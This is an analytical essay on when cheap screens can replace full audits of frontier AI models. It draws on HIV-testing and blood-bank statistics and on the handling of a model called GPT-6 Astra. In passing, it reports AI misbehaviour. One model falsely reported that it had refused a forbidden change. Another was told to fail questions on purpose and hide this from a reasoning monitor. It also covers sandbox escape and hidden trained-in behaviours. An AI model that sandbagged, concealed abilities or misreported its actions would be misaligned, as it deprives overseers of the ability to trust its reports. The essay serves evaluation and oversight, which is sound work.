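The calculation assumes that a developer audits one model at a time on a fixed schedule. In practice, developers release many versions and use their own rules to decide which ones get a full assessment.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) only if their abilities have risen significantly and unexpectedly. That saves effort on versions that are probably harmless, but somebody has to test an update to find out that it has improved unexpectedly, so the rule works only if every version gets at least a cheap screen.

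OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document from May, also sets no score or date at which expert or outside assessments become compulsory. It applies to models OpenAI has released and only in some cases to models the company uses internally.

When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it has to record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. A developer could make screening safer by writing such conditions for every screen that replaces an audit, so that staff know in advance which changes call for a new test. For example, if a model passes partly because it can't run for days without help, then software that lets it do so should cancel the pass.

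Anthropic reports on risk both at regular intervals and in response to new models. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. If it judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from that judgement to publish an analysis.

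The policy doesn't define "significantly". The 2024 version called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with training efficiency, or after six months of improvements made following the main training run. A numeric threshold is easier for outsiders to check, but it can miss a dangerous ability that appears after a smaller increase.

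A series of small improvements could also fail to set off the newer trigger. Anthropic counts the safety reports that accompany new models as public analyses, so each release can raise the baseline for judging the next. If every new version had a time horizon 25% longer than the last, each increase might look insignificant, but after four releases the horizon would be 2.4 times as long. The scheduled Risk Reports only partly solve this problem, because horizons grow 3.2-fold in six months at the rate that Kinniment and colleagues found.

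Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model meets the trigger, and outside experts may disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. That disagreement was about a threshold, whereas the trigger compares one model with another, but both depend on similar judgements about ability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which discusses an earlier version of the policy, raised the related concern that Risk Reports improve transparency but still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

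The rule on outside review has a similar gap. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if the public version of a Risk Report omits important information and the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The trust that helps govern the company can also request a review. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, the review is not required, even though that conclusion most needs checking. Anthropic has also invited reviews that its policy did not require, including METR's.

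The European Union comes closest to allowing a screen to replace an audit outright. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, normally calls for independent outside evaluators to test the most capable models. A developer can skip the outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, beyond a negligible margin of error, and the developer must know of no other difference that would raise the risk.

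This is a sensible use of a cheap test, because comparing two similar models is easier than judging one in isolation. But a model could match its predecessor on all the benchmarks and still have gained a dangerous ability that none of them measures, or have learned to hide one. The exemption's reliability also depends on what counts as negligible, and a test as short as ProtocolQA can't distinguish a model that has stayed the same from one that has improved by a few points.

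### Choosing models to audit

A developer or regulator with too few auditors for every model could reserve them for models far more capable than any audited before. Such a model is the most likely to have crossed a threshold, and old screens are least trustworthy on it because nobody has tried them on anything similar. Anthropic adopted a version of this rule when it found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research. It explained in February 2026 that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it liked. The company therefore committed to a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

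The developer should measure each model's gain from the last model that had a full audit, so that a series of small gains can still trigger a new one. At METR's current estimate of how fast time horizons are growing, requiring an audit each time the horizon doubles would mean 3.3 audits a year. Requiring one each time it quadruples would mean 1.7, slightly fewer than the two a year in the developer's original schedule. Neither rule would catch a danger that grows without much change in general ability, for example after extra training on hacking or biology.

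Auditing a random share of models covers dangers that nobody suspected, but it is an inefficient way to find them. If one of a developer's 12 updates in a year is dangerous and auditors examine three at random, they have a 24% chance of finding it, even if the audit detects 95% of dangerous models. Random selection is more useful for measuring the screen's accuracy, because it avoids verification bias. It also makes the process harder to game, as long as someone outside the company draws the sample after the developer has submitted its models.

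Auditors can give some models a higher chance of being drawn than others. Suppose that 20 models have passed a screen, five of them narrowly. Auditors could draw three of those five and two of the other 15. Each audited model would then represent about 1.7 models if it passed narrowly and 7.5 if it passed clearly. If auditors found one dangerous model in each group, they would add these two figures and estimate that about nine of the 20 were dangerous. The estimate would be very rough with only five audits, but the weighting would correct for auditing a larger share of the narrow passes, which are more likely to be dangerous.

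The main weakness of random audits is their small sample size. If ten models chosen at random from those that passed the screen all turn out to be safe, up to 26% of the models that passed could still be dangerous, at 95% confidence. One company would need years to audit enough models to lower that figure much. A regulator could pool random audits from several companies that use the same screen, although the screen may miss different things in different companies' models.

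Screens are safest when used on models that would otherwise go untested. The HIV evidence supports this, since kits did the most good when they went to men who never tested. AI developers may also rarely test some kinds of models, including checkpoints, minor updates, distilled models and research prototypes like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Screening these models needs no break-even calculation, because the developer gives up no audits. It pays for the screens and for auditing any positives, and every dangerous model it finds is a gain.

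However, this approach doesn't free up any auditors, and a developer short of them may later be tempted to skip an audit because a model passed a screen. The developer can guard against that by setting the number of audits before it sees any screening results. It should also reserve some auditors' time for checking positive results, or the new screens will lengthen the queue for confirmation.

Auditors can also examine a whole company at regular intervals. METR (2026) considers this much more promising for risks from misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, than assessing a single model when it is released. METR tried the approach in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents in use inside those companies during a single month. Such an audit can cover models that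 are never released to the public, and it doesn't have to be finished before a launch. But time horizons are currently growing about tenfold a year, so a company that relied on annual audits would need screens in between.

The best audits to replace are those of small updates to a recently audited model, in an area where the screen has detected known dangerous models. Cybersecurity comes closer to meeting that last condition than biology, where OpenAI has no known positives for its Critical level. The developer can then reserve full audits for large jumps in capability and a random sample of models that pass the screen. With two audits a year, auditing each quadrupling of the time horizon would use 1.7 and leave enough for one random audit every three years, which is too few to reveal much about what the screen misses. A third audit each year would allow four random audits every three years.

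## Confirming a positive screen and limiting the model in the meantime

A positive screen only raises a suspicion, and the audit needed to confirm it or rule it out can take weeks. During that time the developer has a model that may be dangerous, staff who want to use it, and often a launch date. Anyone writing rules for the model's use at that point will be tempted to make them too lenient, so the developer should write them before running the screen.

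### Five steps with deadlines

The time limits in this procedure are illustrative.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the positive | Nobody, because the testing software files it automatically | Same day | The model counts as positive |
| Restrict the model | The safety lead on duty | 24 hours | Access closes to everybody except the testers |
| Start the audit | An internal advisory group, which picks auditors who did not run the screen | 7 days | A board committee picks the auditors |
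| Decide whether the model is dangerous | Company leadership, on the group's recommendation | 30 days | The model counts as dangerous |
| Lift or keep the restrictions | Leadership, with the board committee's agreement | 7 days after the decision | The restrictions stay |

If a deadline is missed, the restrictions on the model stay in place. If they expired instead, people busy with a launch could lift them by doing nothing.

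As a first step, the software should save the initial result of a screen, along with the model version and test settings, before anybody can start another run. This prevents a developer from repeating the screen until the model passes. If a screen catches a dangerous model in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent, the model will pass at least one of three runs 49% of the time.

The table's division of authority is similar to the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, where the company's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, its leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In the table, however, a single person on duty imposes the first restrictions, because a committee may take days to meet. The board committee must also agree before leadership lifts them, because leadership is under the most pressure to launch.

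OpenAI already sets a deadline for checking one kind of alarm. Its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when an AI agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. In June, before the Hugging Face breach, on-call staff let an evaluation continue after an alert.

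### How OpenAI handled Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the best public example of a developer acting on a suspicion and later confirming it. In early August 2026, a few days of internal tests showed large gains in programming and hacking. OpenAI combined these results with expert assessments and concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It published an announcement the next day without naming any test or giving any score, so outsiders could not judge how strong the evidence was.

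| Date in 2026 | Judgement | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | OpenAI pauses Astra work that falls short of stricter security rules and monitors all agentic use |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Many Astra workloads are still on hold, as is the largest planned training run |
| 28 August | No new announcement | The large training run restarts under the new rules |
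| 1 September | Critical | Some small experimental runs stay on hold |
| 3 September | Critical, with safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient | OpenAI releases Astra but limits its most advanced hacking abilities to approved users |

The stricter rules included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and encryption of the model's weights. Work that met them could continue, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the secure environments first. This order made sense because some of that research would help decide whether the restrictions could end. The company also voluntarily told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

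The suspicion about Astra caused only some of these delays. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its systems after the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra played no part. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety concerns. Because the two causes overlapped, nobody can tell how much OpenAI would have stopped because of the Astra results alone.

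OpenAI used harder and more realistic evidence to confirm the positive screen. Besides running automated tests, including the one built from recently disclosed flaws, it had experts run Astra against a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results but could not offer ideas or steer the work, because the Critical threshold concerns what a model can do without human help. Astra built a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours, and its attack on the browser escaped the sandbox, the barrier that normally contains malicious code. These demonstrations match the threshold's wording much more closely than any benchmark score does.

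Outside testers confirmed the jump in ability but not the Critical rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real products, which the company had sorted by predicted difficulty. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges, 30% on the medium and 39% on the hard, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was between 14% and 17% on all three. Astra also took control of a process in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that test, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

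The UK's AISI examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning. It had little time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, according to the system card OpenAI published on release day. AISI later reported that Astra had beaten AISI's hardest simulated network. This result supports the Critical rating, but the report came too late to inform the release.

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. By the time OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level, it already considered its safeguards sufficient, so development never fully halted. The large training run had restarted four days before the confirmation. This did little harm if the interim restrictions worked, since they had applied from the start. But a less careful company could avoid a halt in bad faith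 by delaying confirmation until it was ready to launch. A fixed deadline for the decision, after which an undecided case is treated as dangerous, would prevent that.

Even after confirming that a model is dangerous, the developer can replace interim restrictions with permanent safeguards once those safeguards have passed their own tests. Under its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept attack, compared with 92% for users in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. Four private companies also tried to break the safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. However, OpenAI published the detailed evidence only when it released Astra, two days after announcing the Critical finding, so outsiders had no time to examine the evidence before the release.

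### Restricting first or waiting for proof

Restricting a model on suspicion wastes time and money if the screen was wrong. Waiting for proof leaves people exposed if it was right. The better default depends on how likely the positive is to be true:

restrict if: chance that the positive is true × weekly harm > chance that it is false × weekly cost of restrictions

The drawbacks of limiting a model until a positive screen is confirmed matter only if the positive is false, because a dangerous model would need restrictions anyway. The screen's specificity is very important because it determines how many safe models test positive.

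In the following illustration, one tested model in ten is dangerous and the screen detects 80% of those. An unrestricted dangerous model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each week of causing $200 billion in damage, so the expected harm is $20 million a week. Light restrictions, such as isolation and monitoring, cost $10 million a week, and a full pause costs $100 million. Both prevent all the harm.

| Specificity | Positives that are true | Expected harm prevented per week | Expected cost of light restrictions | Expected cost of a full pause |
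|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | $18 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| 90% | 47% | $9 million | $5 million | $53 million |
| 70% | 23% | $5 million | $8 million | $77 million |

If the screen's specificity is 99%, even a full pause is worthwhile. At 90%, only light restrictions are worthwhile, and at 70%, neither option is. A developer can therefore act on weaker evidence if it has light restrictions ready. A longer audit increases the harm from leaving the model unrestricted and the burden of restricting it by the same factor, so it doesn't change which default is better, but it increases the loss from choosing the wrong one.

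These results depend on the assumed chance of disaster, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. If it were ten times higher, light restrictions would be worthwhile in every row and a full pause in the first two. The kind of harm also favors caution, since one of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to stop once it began. A company can recover from an unnecessary month of delay, so restricting first is the better default for such abilities, unless the screen raises so many false alarms that staff stop taking it seriously.

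False positives can be common among new positives. In two Ugandan fishing communities, 51 men had a reactive HIV self-test, but 35 of them already knew that they had HIV. Of the other 16, 14 went for confirmation and seven had the virus, according to *Feasibility, acceptability and preliminary effects of a social network-based, peer-led HIV self-testing*. Among all the men whose status was known, 86% of the positives were true, but among the new positives that were checked, only 50% were. A developer that judges its screen partly on models it already knows to be dangerous will likewise overestimate how likely a new positive is to be true. The Indian study *Feasibility of HIV self-test implementation among Mizo youths* found a similar pattern. Eleven of 13 people with reactive results came for confirmation, but the testing centre found only five infections among all the participants it saw,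 so at least six of the 11 were false positives. Both samples are very small.

How well light restrictions work depends on the model. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, which is much less of a burden than stopping the activity. But a monitor that reads only a model's written reasoning can miss a lot. When OpenAI told Astra to fail some questions on purpose and conceal it, such a monitor caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors on one test, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that also saw the model's actions caught every attack in a test where Astra was told to break into a decoy system. Cutting off network access should come before monitoring in the list of restrictions because it does not depend on detecting misbehavior.

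### What makes a confirmation informative

Repeating the same screen adds little information, because a leaked answer or a badly chosen task will distort the result again. An audit adds most when its errors are unrelated to the screen's. In the example above with 90% specificity, a positive had a 47% chance of being true. A second positive from a test of the same quality with unrelated errors would raise that to 88%, but the chance would stay at 47% if the second test shared all of the first one's errors.

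The easiest way to do this is to use different tasks. Each time OpenAI moved to a new kind of task, from known flaws to recent ones and then to real products, it ruled out a possible innocent explanation for the previous score.

Stronger elicitation matters most when the audit might clear the model. A success counts however weak the attempt, but when a weak attempt fails, auditors learn little about what a determined attacker could get the model to do. For example, an audit that stopped after a day would have missed Astra's break-in to the browser. Auditors should have at least as much time, computing power and freedom from refusals as the screen had, and preferably much more.

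Outside evaluators bring different assumptions and have less to gain from a particular answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says that they can help confirm that a developer's own tests measure what they should. Independence matters less when a company declares its own model dangerous, as OpenAI did, because that finding goes against its commercial interest. It matters more when an audit could lift restrictions before a launch, because the company then benefits from a finding that the model is safe. A developer that can afford only a few outside audits should use them to check the findings that clear a model.

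Companies do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. A few outside organisations did much of the rest, and some of them received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators also often get too little time, information and access to the model. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Under these conditions, an outside audit may be more independent than an internal one but worse at finding a dangerous ability.

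### When the audit contradicts the screen

A negative audit after a positive screen does not prove that the model is safe. In the same example, the model had a 10% chance of being dangerous before any test and a 47% chance after the positive screen. The table shows the chance that remains after a negative audit, assuming the audit correctly clears 95% of harmless models and its errors are unrelated to the screen's.

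| Share of dangerous models the audit detects | Chance that the model is dangerous after a negative audit |
|---|---|
| 95% | 4% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 60% | 27% |

After a model fails the screen, passing an audit brings the chance that it is dangerous back down to the original 10% only if the audit detects at least about 88% of dangerous models. If the audit detects fewer, the model is still more likely to be dangerous than one that nobody has tested.

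The developer should first find out why the results differ. Staff can read the screen's transcripts to see whether the model did the task or took a shortcut. They can also check whether the auditors had less time, used fewer tools or got more refusals. If either explanation holds, they can fix the faulty test and repeat it. If not, they need a third test of a different kind, and the restrictions should stay until it is finished.

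HIV programmes resolve disagreements similarly. *On Campus HIV Self-Testing Distribution at Tertiary Level Colleges in Zimbabwe* describes 18 students who took two blood tests after a reactive self-test. Both tests were positive for 14 students and negative for three. The last student had one positive and one unclear result, so a health facility retested the student and confirmed the infection.

AI audits have an advantage over HIV testing, because a successful demonstration can prove that a model has an ability. A high score on a set of questions is only a proxy, and a good audit can overturn it. But if a screen recorded a real, working attack, no number of later failures can show that the model is unable to carry one out, so OpenAI's successful attacks carry more weight than Irregular's failure to see one against a fully hardened target. Astra failed all seven of Irregular's hardest challenges,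 but with so few attempts, its true success rate on such challenges could still be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence.

The auditors and the developer will sometimes disagree. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside a company, proposes publishing unresolved disagreements alongside the findings. It also cites a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a company could remove sensitive details from a published assessment but not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Publication would let regulators and other experts look at the evidence before the developer lifts its restrictions, though it would not settle who is right.

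If the audit withstands scrutiny and leadership clears the model, the developer should still keep a record of the positive result, because it needs the case to measure the screen's specificity. Several false alarms with the same cause are a good reason to repair the screen rather than raise its cut-off.

### How often anybody follows up

There is little public evidence that companies act on warnings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and other outside evaluators. It identified 211 adverse findings, of which 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only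 one case led to binding action.

The true rate of follow-up is probably higher than the remaining 14%. The study counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it to the finding, so it missed anything a company fixed quietly. Some findings may also have reached a company after it had already solved the problem. But outsiders can't tell whether a company fixed a problem quietly or didn't fix it, and a regulator can't rely on follow-up it can't check.

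People with reactive HIV self-tests follow up much more often. In *Linkage to care and prevention after HIV self‐testing*, Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2024) combined 124 studies and found that 92% went for a confirmatory test. Of those newly diagnosed, 89% started treatment, and starting treatment is the closer parallel to a company responding to an evaluator's finding. To match the 89% rate, AI companies would have to have privately addressed about 87% of the 154 findings that had no adequate public response.

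The 92% may be somewhat too high. It falls to 82% in randomised trials, which may keep better track of people who drop out, and to 86% in high-income countries. Results also vary widely from place to place. In *Linkage to HIV Care Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, a South African study of 67 young people who reported a positive self-test, only 43% sought confirmation. Oddly, more of them (79%) said they had been linked to HIV care, and the researchers had no clinic records to check either figure.

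Missed follow-up has the same effect as a less sensitive test. If a self-test detects 92% of infections but only 82% of the people it flags go for confirmation, the programme confirms 75% of infections. An AI screen that detects 70% of dangerous models would lead to action on only 35% of them if the developer followed up half of the positive results.

Confirmation of an HIV self-test is often slow. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 85 days between joining a study and reaching any health service after a reactive result. This overstates the delay, because people did not necessarily test on the day they joined. *Comprehensive approach to HIV/AIDS testing and linkage to treatment* reports that 32 of 40 people who accepted help in a Brazilian programme reached HIV services within 90 days, after 51 days on average. In the South African study, 16% sought care within a week and 27% took more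 than a month. OpenAI took 25 days from its first announcement about Astra to the Critical finding, which is quick by comparison, but the company had chosen to make this case public.

Support may increase follow-up, but the evidence is uncertain. *Counseling Supporting HIV Self-Testing and Linkage to Care* found that 93% of men sought laboratory confirmation in studies with active counselling and 79% in studies with passive counselling. The 79% figure comes from only five studies and has an uncertainty range of 18% to 98%. In the larger review by Zhang and colleagues, people who had help with the self-test were more likely to seek confirmation, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for other features of the studies.

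AI companies' policies describe what should happen in more detail than when it should happen. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards prove inadequate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* adds that these policies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. It also urges Anthropic to restore commitments to pause that the company weakened in the third version of its policy. Anthropic's 30-day limit for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model starts only once the company judges the model riskier. OpenAI did not say on 7 August when it would decide whether Astra was Critical.

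The lack of a deadline does less damage when safeguards are already in place. Under Astra's precautionary High rating in biology, for example, the matching safeguards stay on while the question is open, so waiting mainly inconveniences legitimate biologists. A finding from an outside evaluator usually triggers no safeguards by default, so the model stays in use while the company considers its answer. The Belfer Center recommends formal rules for response, repair and follow-up, modelled on those for food, drugs and transport. A regulator could begin by requiring companies to reply publicly to every serious finding within 30 days, even if only to say that they disagree and why.

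## Calculating the risk left after a negative screen

Following up every positive result does not catch dangerous models that pass the screen. Blood banks have the same problem. They test every donation for HIV, but a donor who caught the virus a few days earlier can still test negative. They therefore estimate the residual risk, the risk that remains after a donation has passed every test.

### How blood banks estimate it

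According to WHO's *Guidelines on estimation of residual risk of HIV, HBV or HCV infections*, the risk depends mainly on how often donors become infected and how long an infection escapes the test. *Residual risk of HIV, HBV, and HCV transmission through blood transfusion*, a study from Benin, writes out the standard formula:

residual risk per donation = new infections per person-year × window in days ÷ 365

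The tests miss a donation only if the donor became infected within the window before giving blood. The chance of that is the yearly infection rate multiplied by the fraction of a year that the window lasts. With 2 infections per 100,000 person-years and a 9-day window, the calculation is:

(2 ÷ 100,000) × (9 ÷ 365) = 0.00000049, or about 1 in 2 million donations

The window for donated blood is shorter than the ones for people testing themselves, because it leaves out the first days after infection, when the blood contains too little virus to infect a patient. *Prevalence, incidence and residual risk of transfusion transmitted viruses* (Grubyte, Urboniene and colleagues, 2021) lists WHO's values for HIV as 21 days for an antibody test and 4 days for a virus test on a single donation. At the same infection rate, switching from the antibody test to the virus test cuts the risk by about 80%.

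The UK's blood services publish their estimate every year through an advisory committee, JPAC. Its *Estimated residual risk for HBV, HCV and HIV* (2025) puts the HIV risk for 2022 to 2024 at 0.10 per million donations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.17). At 1.7 million donations a year, the tests would miss one infectious donation about every six years. In the United States, the risk fell from 0.45 to 0.23 per million as the rate of new infections among donors fell from 2.22 to 1.03 per 100,000 person-years, according to *Current advances in 2025* (Saifee, Andrews and colleagues, 2026).

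Estimates of such small risks are based on very few cases. The UK estimate for HIV had been 0.05 per million a year earlier, and it doubled largely because six regular donors became infected in 2024 instead of the usual two or three. JPAC found no new hepatitis C infections among regular donors in three years, so it calculated the risk as if there had been one and reported "less than 0.01" per million. An AI developer that has never found a dangerous model could likewise calculate its risk as if it had found one.

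Developers can't use the formula itself, because nobody knows how often models cross a capability threshold. A finished model that passes a screen also doesn't start to fail it a few days later, as an infected donor would, so it is easier to count models than days.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer releases 40 models and updates a year, two of which are dangerous, meaning above a capability threshold. It used to audit all 40. Now it audits 10 directly and screens the other 30, then audits any that the screen flags. The dangerous models are spread evenly between the two groups. The screen has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The audit detects 95% of dangerous models and raises no false alarms. All these inputs are invented. The fractions in the table are averages over many years.

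| Route | Models | Dangerous models | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited directly | 10 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Screened and passed | 26 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Screened, flagged and audited | 4 | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| Total | 40 | 2 | 0.39 |

Audits fall from 40 to 14. Missed models rise from 0.10 to 0.39 a year, or from one every ten years to one every two and a half. The chance of missing at least one over five years rises from 39% to 85%.

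Misses rise this much because the developer finds a dangerous model in the screened group only if both tests detect it:

share of dangerous models found = 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

About 1.2% of the models that pass the screen are dangerous, compared with 5% of all releases. The next table varies the number of dangerous models and the screen's sensitivity.

| Dangerous models a year | Screen's sensitivity | Audits a year | Missed a year | Missed if all 40 are audited | Dangerous share of models that pass the screen |
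|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80% | 13 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 60% | 14 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 80% | 14 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 95% | 14 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 80% | 17 | 1.54 | 0.40 | 5.3% |

With an 80% screen, the developer misses nearly four times as many dangerous models as it would by auditing everything, whatever the prevalence. Prevalence determines whether that means one extra miss in 17 years or more than one a year, and how much of the auditors' time goes on false alarms. In the main example, 30% of the flagged models are dangerous, but with 0.4 dangerous models a year, only 7% are. *Prevalence Threshold (ϕe) and the Geometry of Screening Curves* (Balayla, 2020) gives a formula for the prevalence below which positive results lose reliability fastest. For this screen it is 26%, so a developer whose models are mostly safe should expect most positives to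 be false.

The developer can reduce misses without extra testing by carefully choosing which 10 models to audit directly. If those 10 include three quarters of the dangerous models instead of one quarter, the expected number of misses falls from 0.39 to about 0.20.

Results like these depend on the accuracy figures used to calculate them. *Adversarial and Amiable Inference in Medical Diagnosis, Reliability, and Survival Analysis* (Singpurwalla, Arnold and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier analysis of AIDS screening data, which concluded that estimates of prevalence and predictive value are not credible unless sensitivity and specificity are precisely known. A screen that caught all three of three known dangerous models could still have a sensitivity of only 37%, in which case the developer would miss one dangerous model a year.

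### When tests miss the same models

Adding a second cheap screen looks like an easy way to reduce misses. If two screens each miss 20% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, both miss only 4%. If they share a blind spot, both still miss 20%. For cases in between, the formula is:

chance that both miss = m² + c × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share that each screen misses, and c is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The table applies the formula to the 40-release example, with an audit whenever either screen is positive.

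| Correlation between misses | Dangerous models that both screens miss | Total missed a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.16 |
| 0.39 | 10% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.39 |

The middle row uses a correlation that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured among language models. Nine leading models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when the nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. A standard formula converts the average correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

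9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result, with ten open-weight models worth about 3.5 independent judges. People often disagree about how to read a sentence, so these numbers may not carry over to tests of hacking or biology. But many AI screens use a language model to grade answers, and those graders may well make the same mistakes.

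Using better graders may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), cheap specialised judges and larger language models made many of the same errors, so passing cases from the cheap judges to the larger models brought only small gains. A developer that grades its screen with one model and its audit with a bigger model from the same company is less protected than it appears.

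The evidence on tests that search for hidden problems is more encouraging. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had five AI models look for flaws in 50 bioinformatics tasks, in which experts had already identified 24 problems. Each model found between 33% and 54% of the problems, and together they found 83%. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have found about 95%, and if the weaker models had found nothing new, the total would have been 54%. The models therefore tended to miss some of the same problems, but using all five was worthwhile, especially as the whole exercise cost less than $15. However, they produced 383 findings for people to sort through.

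In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a real audit. They trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as a secret political loyalty, and had an AI agent look for it with various tools. The agent's success rate averaged 51% on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no extra tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary conversation. The same agent used every tool, so its weaknesses may explain part of this.

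Averages can also hide useful differences between tools. The agent did slightly worse overall with transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool, than with conversation alone. But it identified the models that defer too much to users more often with Petri, in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17. It identified the models with a hidden concern for animal welfare less often, in 37 runs compared with 60. A developer choosing a second test should look at which cases it catches as well as its overall score.

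These success rates also make the 95% detection rate assumed for the audit look optimistic, although human experts may do better than a single AI agent. If audits detected only half of dangerous models, auditing all 40 releases would miss 1.0 dangerous models a year and the mixed scheme would miss 1.15. The difference is small only because the audits would already miss so many.

Repeating a test helps with a different kind of miss, the kind caused by chance. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models repeatedly on 20 customer-service and IT tasks and counted the runs in which they made unauthorised changes that nobody could properly undo. No model caused such damage in every run of any task. The most capable model caused it on one task, in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run of that task would miss the problem 84% of the time. Eighteen independent runs would reduce the chance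 of missing it to below 5%.

Khurdi also found that one family of models made a forbidden change and then reported that it had refused. Repeating the test would not have exposed this, because any grader who read only the transcript would have marked those runs as safe. Comparing the database before and after revealed the damage. Two tests are much less likely to miss the same failures if they rely on different kinds of evidence.

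Tests that agree with each other may still miss the same problems. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that detecting an error common to all the evaluators from their scores requires an outside check or extra assumptions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity can sometimes reveal such errors, which gives developers a reason to let auditors see more than a model's answers.

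### Auditing models that passed

Developers also need an outside check on the screen itself, and that check has to include models that passed. Auditing only the models that screened positive causes verification bias, which hides the screen's misses. This bias is common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major journals that found it in 54% of them.

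*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. Doctors biopsy most patients with an abnormal scan but only a tenth of those with a normal one.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
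| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only one in ten patients with a normal scan had a biopsy, so the five cancers found in that group represent about 50. When both groups are scaled up to include patients who had no biopsy, the scan detected an estimated 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%.

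The same correction works for AI. If a developer audits every positive and a random share of the negatives, the formula is:

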